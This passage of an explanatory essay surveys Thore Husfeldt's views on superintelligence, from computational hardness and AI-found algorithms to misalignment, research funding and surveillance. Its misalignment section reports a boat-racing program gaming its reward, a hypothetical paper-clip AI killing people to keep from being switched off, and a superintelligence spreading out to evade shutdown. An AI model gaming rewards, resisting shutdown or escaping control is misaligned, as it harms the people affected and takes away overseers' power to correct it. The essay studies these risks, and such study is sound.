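Approximation also has limits. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless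 P equals NP. Gwern's examples still hold, because a guarantee has to cover the worst inputs, while a delivery company only has to plan its own routes.

### AI-found algorithms as a test

The same release included faster algorithms for two of the most basic tasks in computing, which offer a test of how much a very capable AI can gain by improving the methods it runs on. The first task is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method, published by James Cooley and John Tukey in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* operations for *n* samples. The second is multiplying two *n*-digit numbers. Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had brought that down to about *n* log *n* steps, and according to Harvey, most experts believed that nobody could do better.

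OpenAI's model did slightly better on both. For multiplication, it lowered the exponent of log *n* from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². Even for numbers with 10⁸⁰ digits, one for every atom in the observable universe, this reduces *n* log *n* by only about one part in 10⁵⁴. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous, because for large enough *n* it exceeds every gain that people had made since 1971.

On 24 November OpenAI published a much larger improvement for the Fourier transform, with a proof that almost no further improvement is possible. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result concerns linear circuits, where each operation forms a weighted sum of two values. About *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm, and every such circuit needs at least a constant multiple of *n*√(log *n*). For a million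 samples, √(log *n*) is about 4.5, compared with 20 for log *n*. Maier concludes that even a perfect implementation would save a factor of four or five at most, before counting constant factors that could cancel the gain.

Matrix multiplication matters more for self-improvement, because neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. In October OpenAI's model reduced the time to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices from about *n*^2.37 to *n*^2.25, and in November it proved that no method has a smaller exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the new exponent would make multiplication about three times faster if the constant factors were equal, which they probably aren't. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes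 in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of the recent AI-found algorithms appear to have constant factors too large for the algorithms to make a difference at any practical size.

Experts therefore wrongly thought that multiplication could not get faster, and many overestimated how fast matrix multiplication could get. These errors weaken any forecast about takeoff that relies on expert intuition about what is computationally possible, including Husfeldt's. The proofs give some support to the idea of diminishing returns, since an AI system can't keep speeding itself up by finding ever better exponents for matrix multiplication. But they limit only a few basic operations. A system could still improve through better training methods, better chips or more of them, and no theorem shows how far that would go.

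There have at least been warning signs of a takeoff. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said that a self-improving superintelligence would not emerge from some hacker's basement without warning. They expected AI agents to escape containment and solve famous mathematical problems first, and said that this would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks that time has come. Forecasters still disagree by a decade or more about when AI will be able to do all of its own research.

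## Misalignment, precaution and surveillance

Husfeldt doubts that anyone will find a superintelligent program, but he accepts that one could do great harm. His 2015 essay mostly follows Bostrom on misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users want. By 2019 he was more worried about what people might do with the AI they already had.

### An obedient machine is dangerous enough

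Bostrom's book opens with a fable about birds who look for an owl chick to help them build nests, forgetting that the owl will grow up and probably eat them. Husfeldt retells the fable, but notes that a superintelligence could be dangerous without an owl's appetite, since even a servant that merely carried out orders could be terrible.

Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine that makes paper clips. It might turn everything, including people, into paper clips. If its owners word the order more carefully, it might first make itself more intelligent to do the job better, and turn the solar system into microprocessors. Each time they make the order more precise, the machine may find a more intricate way to do something they never wanted.

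Husfeldt illustrates misalignment with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, played by Mickey Mouse in Disney's *Fantasia*. The apprentice orders an enchanted broom to fill a bathtub, and the broom keeps fetching water long after the tub is full. It bears him no malice, and he escapes drowning only because the sorcerer comes home. Husfeldt adds that a superintelligent broom would probably have killed the apprentice and thrown his body into the tub, because a body is 70% water and this would have filled the tub faster.

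He thinks such stories are more than word games. Every programmer and legislator knows that if people or machines can misread an instruction, sooner or later they will. OpenAI ran into a harmless case in 2016, when it trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It outscored human players while crashing into other boats and catching fire. The designers could see what had gone wrong and try again, but Husfeldt thinks people would get only one chance with a superintelligence.

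In the 2019 interview, Arildsen quotes Husfeldt giving a different version of the paper-clip story. Someone asks a computer to make a million paper clips as cheaply as possible. The computer can't do the job if it no longer exists, and people are the greatest threat to its existence, so unless someone has told it not to, it will kill everyone before making the first paper clip. In the 2015 version the harm comes from carrying out the task too literally, whereas here it comes from self-preservation, which would help with almost any task. The computer would have a reason to protect itself even without a fear of death, once it worked out that it couldn't finish the job if someone switched it off.

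Husfeldt says this computer would not be particularly clever or malicious. It needn't be malicious, but it would have to be very clever. A million paper clips is a small order, and the cheapest way to fill it would normally be to buy them from a factory. Killing everyone makes sense only for a computer that expects people to interfere and can easily defeat all of them. Such a computer is close to the superintelligence of the 2015 essay. Arildsen reports that Husfeldt called the example fictional and absurd, but thought something like it was possible for the first time in history.

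Husfeldt sees two obstacles to switching off a superintelligence. He expects it to foresee the attempt and spread out beforehand. Even if the off switch worked, the people who control it would need a reason to use it. If companies or armies are racing to build the first superintelligence, none of them will want to stop, for fear that a rival will carry on. He thinks civilisation has a poor record of preventing global harm when some people stand to gain from it.

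Even if governments agreed on who may build a superintelligence, someone would still have to write down what it should value. Husfeldt asks whether the paper-clip machine should make sure that no children die, whether it should then also prevent abortions, and whether it is in an alcoholic's interest to get alcohol. People have argued about such questions since philosophy began. Bostrom considers leaving these questions to the machine, which would work out what people want by reading their flawed descriptions charitably. Husfeldt finds this thought-provoking but asks what would motivate a vastly superior intellect to follow any such rules.

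In a footnote, Husfeldt says he particularly likes the idea of giving the machine a craving for cryptographic puzzles whose answers people already know. People could then reward good behaviour with the answers. This works only if the machine can neither solve the puzzles itself nor trick or force someone into revealing the answers. If it did work, computational hardness would protect people even after a superintelligence arrived.

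### A wager on hardness

Husfeldt writes that if his search argument is right, there is nothing to worry about. Superintelligence would deserve no more attention than an imminent alien invasion, demons from the seabed or overpopulation on Venus. But he concedes that he may be wrong, because his argument relies on the difficulty of a problem he can't define. He still considers his reasons better grounded than Bostrom's extrapolations. But if Bostrom is right, humanity will soon be dead unless it invests in Bostrom's research agenda. Husfeldt concludes that it may be wise to take the worry seriously anyway, as in Pascal's wager, which holds that people should bet on God's existence because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain eternal happiness if they were right.

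Husfeldt puts no numbers on his wager, but a rough calculation shows what it requires. Suppose a research programme on controlling superintelligence costs $1 billion. Charities that hand out malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so they could save about 200,000 people with the same money. Extinction would kill about 8 billion. To do as much good as the nets, the research would have to lower the chance of extinction by 200,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 40,000. If it could remove only 1% of the danger, the danger would have to be at least 1 in 400. A government willing to spend $10 million to save one life would fund the same research even if the danger were 1 in 800,000.

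Husfeldt might not put the danger that high. If finding a superintelligence were like finding the "Hello, world!" program by blind search, the chance would be far too small to matter on either standard. But most of the danger comes from the possibility that the search argument is wrong. Someone who is 95% sure of the argument, and who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it fails, should put the danger at 0.5%, or 1 in 200. These percentages are illustrative, but it is hard to justify much more than 95% confidence in an argument about a problem that nobody can define.

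The standard objection to this kind of reasoning is that it proves too much. Bostrom himself wrote a well-known version, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising a fabulous reward. If Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, the mugger can promise more. Anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by unlimited stakes can be tricked this way. A reader who commented on Häggström's reply to the essay came close to such stakes by counting all the valuable life that could ever exist in the reachable universe. With stakes that large, almost any probability would be enough to justify precautions, and the same reasoning might also oblige people to prepare for Husfeldt's demons from the seabed.

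The objection is much weaker if the danger to people alive today is 1 in 200. Many people insure their homes against less likely disasters. Superintelligence also differs from demons in that large companies are trying to build it. A more serious difficulty is that the research might not work. The stronger Husfeldt's case that people couldn't control a superintelligence, the less a billion dollars of research is likely to achieve. The research could even do harm if it helped or encouraged someone to build a superintelligence.

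Häggström has never needed a wager, because he already thought in 2015 that superintelligence had a good chance of arriving this century. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he goes much further than Husfeldt did and calls for the world to curb AI development as soon as possible. This would cost far more than a research programme, so justifying it requires a higher probability of disaster or more confidence in the remedy.

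### Research worth doing either way

Husfeldt avoids much of the trouble with tiny probabilities by recommending research that would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. His first example is the problem of expressing human values in a form a computer can use. Algorithms that are nowhere near superintelligent already choose people's news, set their insurance premiums and filter their friends and potential spouses. He thinks it is worth asking how to align such decisions with human values, whether Google's programmers or a hypothetical paternalistic AI wrote the algorithm.

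He returned to the subject on his podcast in March 2017, when, according to ITU, he and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh discussed autonomous weapons and the fair allocation of donated kidneys. Kidney allocation shows why the problem is hard. Suppose one patient is 70 and has waited six years, while another is 30 and has waited one. A program can rank patients by waiting time or by the years of life they would gain, but someone has to decide which matters more, and that can't be worked out mathematically.

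Husfeldt's second example is program verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. He traces some of its difficulties to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem from the 1930s, which he summarises too strongly as showing that formal systems cannot reason about the behaviour of formal systems. Gödel showed that no consistent system of rules that covers arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers, and Alan Turing showed soon afterwards that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. People can still verify many individual programs, but Husfeldt is right that even short ones can be very hard to verify. For example, by Fermat's Last Theorem, no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, and the same holds for every higher power. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample and stop if they find one, but mathematicians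 needed more than 350 years to prove that such a program would run forever.

Verification would not have saved the sorcerer's apprentice, because a broom that floods the house still meets a specification that requires only a full tub. Someone would first have to specify what people actually want, which raises the problem of values again.

The third example, mechanism design, lies between computer science and economics. Researchers look for rules under which people who care only about themselves still do what the designer wants. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Anna and the best rival bid is $80. If she bids $100, she pays $80 and is $20 better off. Bidding $90 wouldn't lower the price, and bidding $70 would lose her the painting, so she gains nothing by understating what it's worth to her.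 Husfeldt suggests that similar incentives might help with the control problem. But an auctioneer knows what the bidders can do, whereas a superintelligence might have options that no designer had thought of.

He was unsure whether any of these fields would accept superintelligence as a legitimate subject. He thought this might depend on social factors within the research communities, or on whether someone outside them was willing to pay.

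### From "goals" to "ethical considerations"

When considering research funding, Husfeldt speculated about what Bostrom's book might change. In 2015 general AI was the most hopeful prospect in AI research. If the public came to see it as a threat, he wrote, researchers would have to move AI from the "goals" section of a research plan to the "ethical considerations", where it would need public scrutiny, much like animal experiments, sensitive medical data or work on dangerous viruses. Such requirements would give researchers a reason to study the control problem. This was a prediction about politics, and Husfeldt did not say outright that funders should impose such requirements.

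In a 2019 interview, Arildsen quotes Husfeldt asking whether funders should reject or fund an application that describes its project as a possible first step towards general AI. Husfeldt doesn't answer the question in the interview. In Arildsen's paraphrase, he imagines that AI researchers might have to describe their safety precautions when they apply for money, as infectious disease researchers already do.

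This would have little direct effect on the most advanced AI of 2026, which comes from companies that don't depend on research grants. Funders could still influence what universities work on, but only a government could impose similar requirements on a company that pays for its own research.

### Surveillance before superintelligence

Arildsen reports that in 2019 Husfeldt worried less about general AI than about people whose values he doesn't share using AI as a weapon. He especially feared that AI would make total surveillance possible on a scale the East German regime could only dream of. He did not fear that the technology would develop values of its own that differed from people's. Both this ranking and the example that follows are Arildsen's paraphrase, not direct quotations.

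Husfeldt considers a man who orders three large beers in a bar within an hour and then gets into his car to drive home. The man's credit card, his phone and the car's locking system all leave digital traces, and a system that combined them could in principle stop him before he started the engine. Husfeldt finds such a system hard to argue against, because it's difficult to claim that the man's privacy matters more than the lives of a group of schoolchildren he might run over.

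But the credit card in this example records what the man bought, and he may have bought two of the beers for friends. A lock that tests his breath before the car will start would be more accurate and need not send information to anyone. The harder problem is that the owner of such a system can use the same records for many other purposes, such as finding out who attends a political meeting, and each new use may have its own good reason.

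Husfeldt could also have argued that citizens must be able to understand the laws that affect them. He uses this argument to defend a simple age of majority in ITU's *Newly appointed professor makes hard explanations easy*, published later that year. A driver whose car wouldn't start because of a pattern in his data could fairly object on the same grounds. Husfeldt doesn't connect the two examples himself, and the argument applies only to systems that people can't explain, so it would not help against a surveillance system with simple, published rules.

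According to Arildsen, Husfeldt thought that existing technology was advanced enough for every totalitarian scenario, even without computers smarter than people. This suggests that he ranked the dangers by how soon they could happen. By the reasoning of his own wager, though, a less likely danger could still deserve more attention if it threatened everyone's life. Husfeldt says that if we live in a society that constantly monitors everything we do, we have "in some way become robots ourselves".

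The two dangers are also connected. In 2015 Husfeldt asked who "we" are when people talk about controlling a superintelligence. The same question applies to a machine that is perfectly aligned with its owner, because such a machine would be very useful to a secret police.

### Since 2020

Husfeldt has no known statements about superintelligence from 2020 or later in Danish, Swedish or English. The opinions above date from 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and he may have changed his mind since.

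He has spoken in public about AI since then, but mainly about education. According to ITU's *ChatGPT here I come* (2023), he and a colleague presented their insights on ChatGPT at a department meeting on 17 January 2023. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *GPT* (2023), a podcast episode from April, he discussed what a university education is for and how GPT makes some exams less useful as signals of ability. Ten days later he spoke at a conference in Copenhagen, and the organisers summarised his talk in lex.dk's *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023).

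By their account, he said that language models such as GPT met the universities' demands for reflection, analysis, creativity and wit, whereas in the 2019 interview Arildsen reported him as saying that existing AI could not solve tasks that nobody had clearly defined. He also expected AI to make skilled programmers much more productive, but thought a weak programmer with an AI assistant would never be better than the assistant. He recommended that universities set stricter demands on knowledge and understanding, and use exams that test the student rather than a chatbot. He added that work should take far less effort to grade than to produce, which is no longer true of an essay that a student can generate in seconds.
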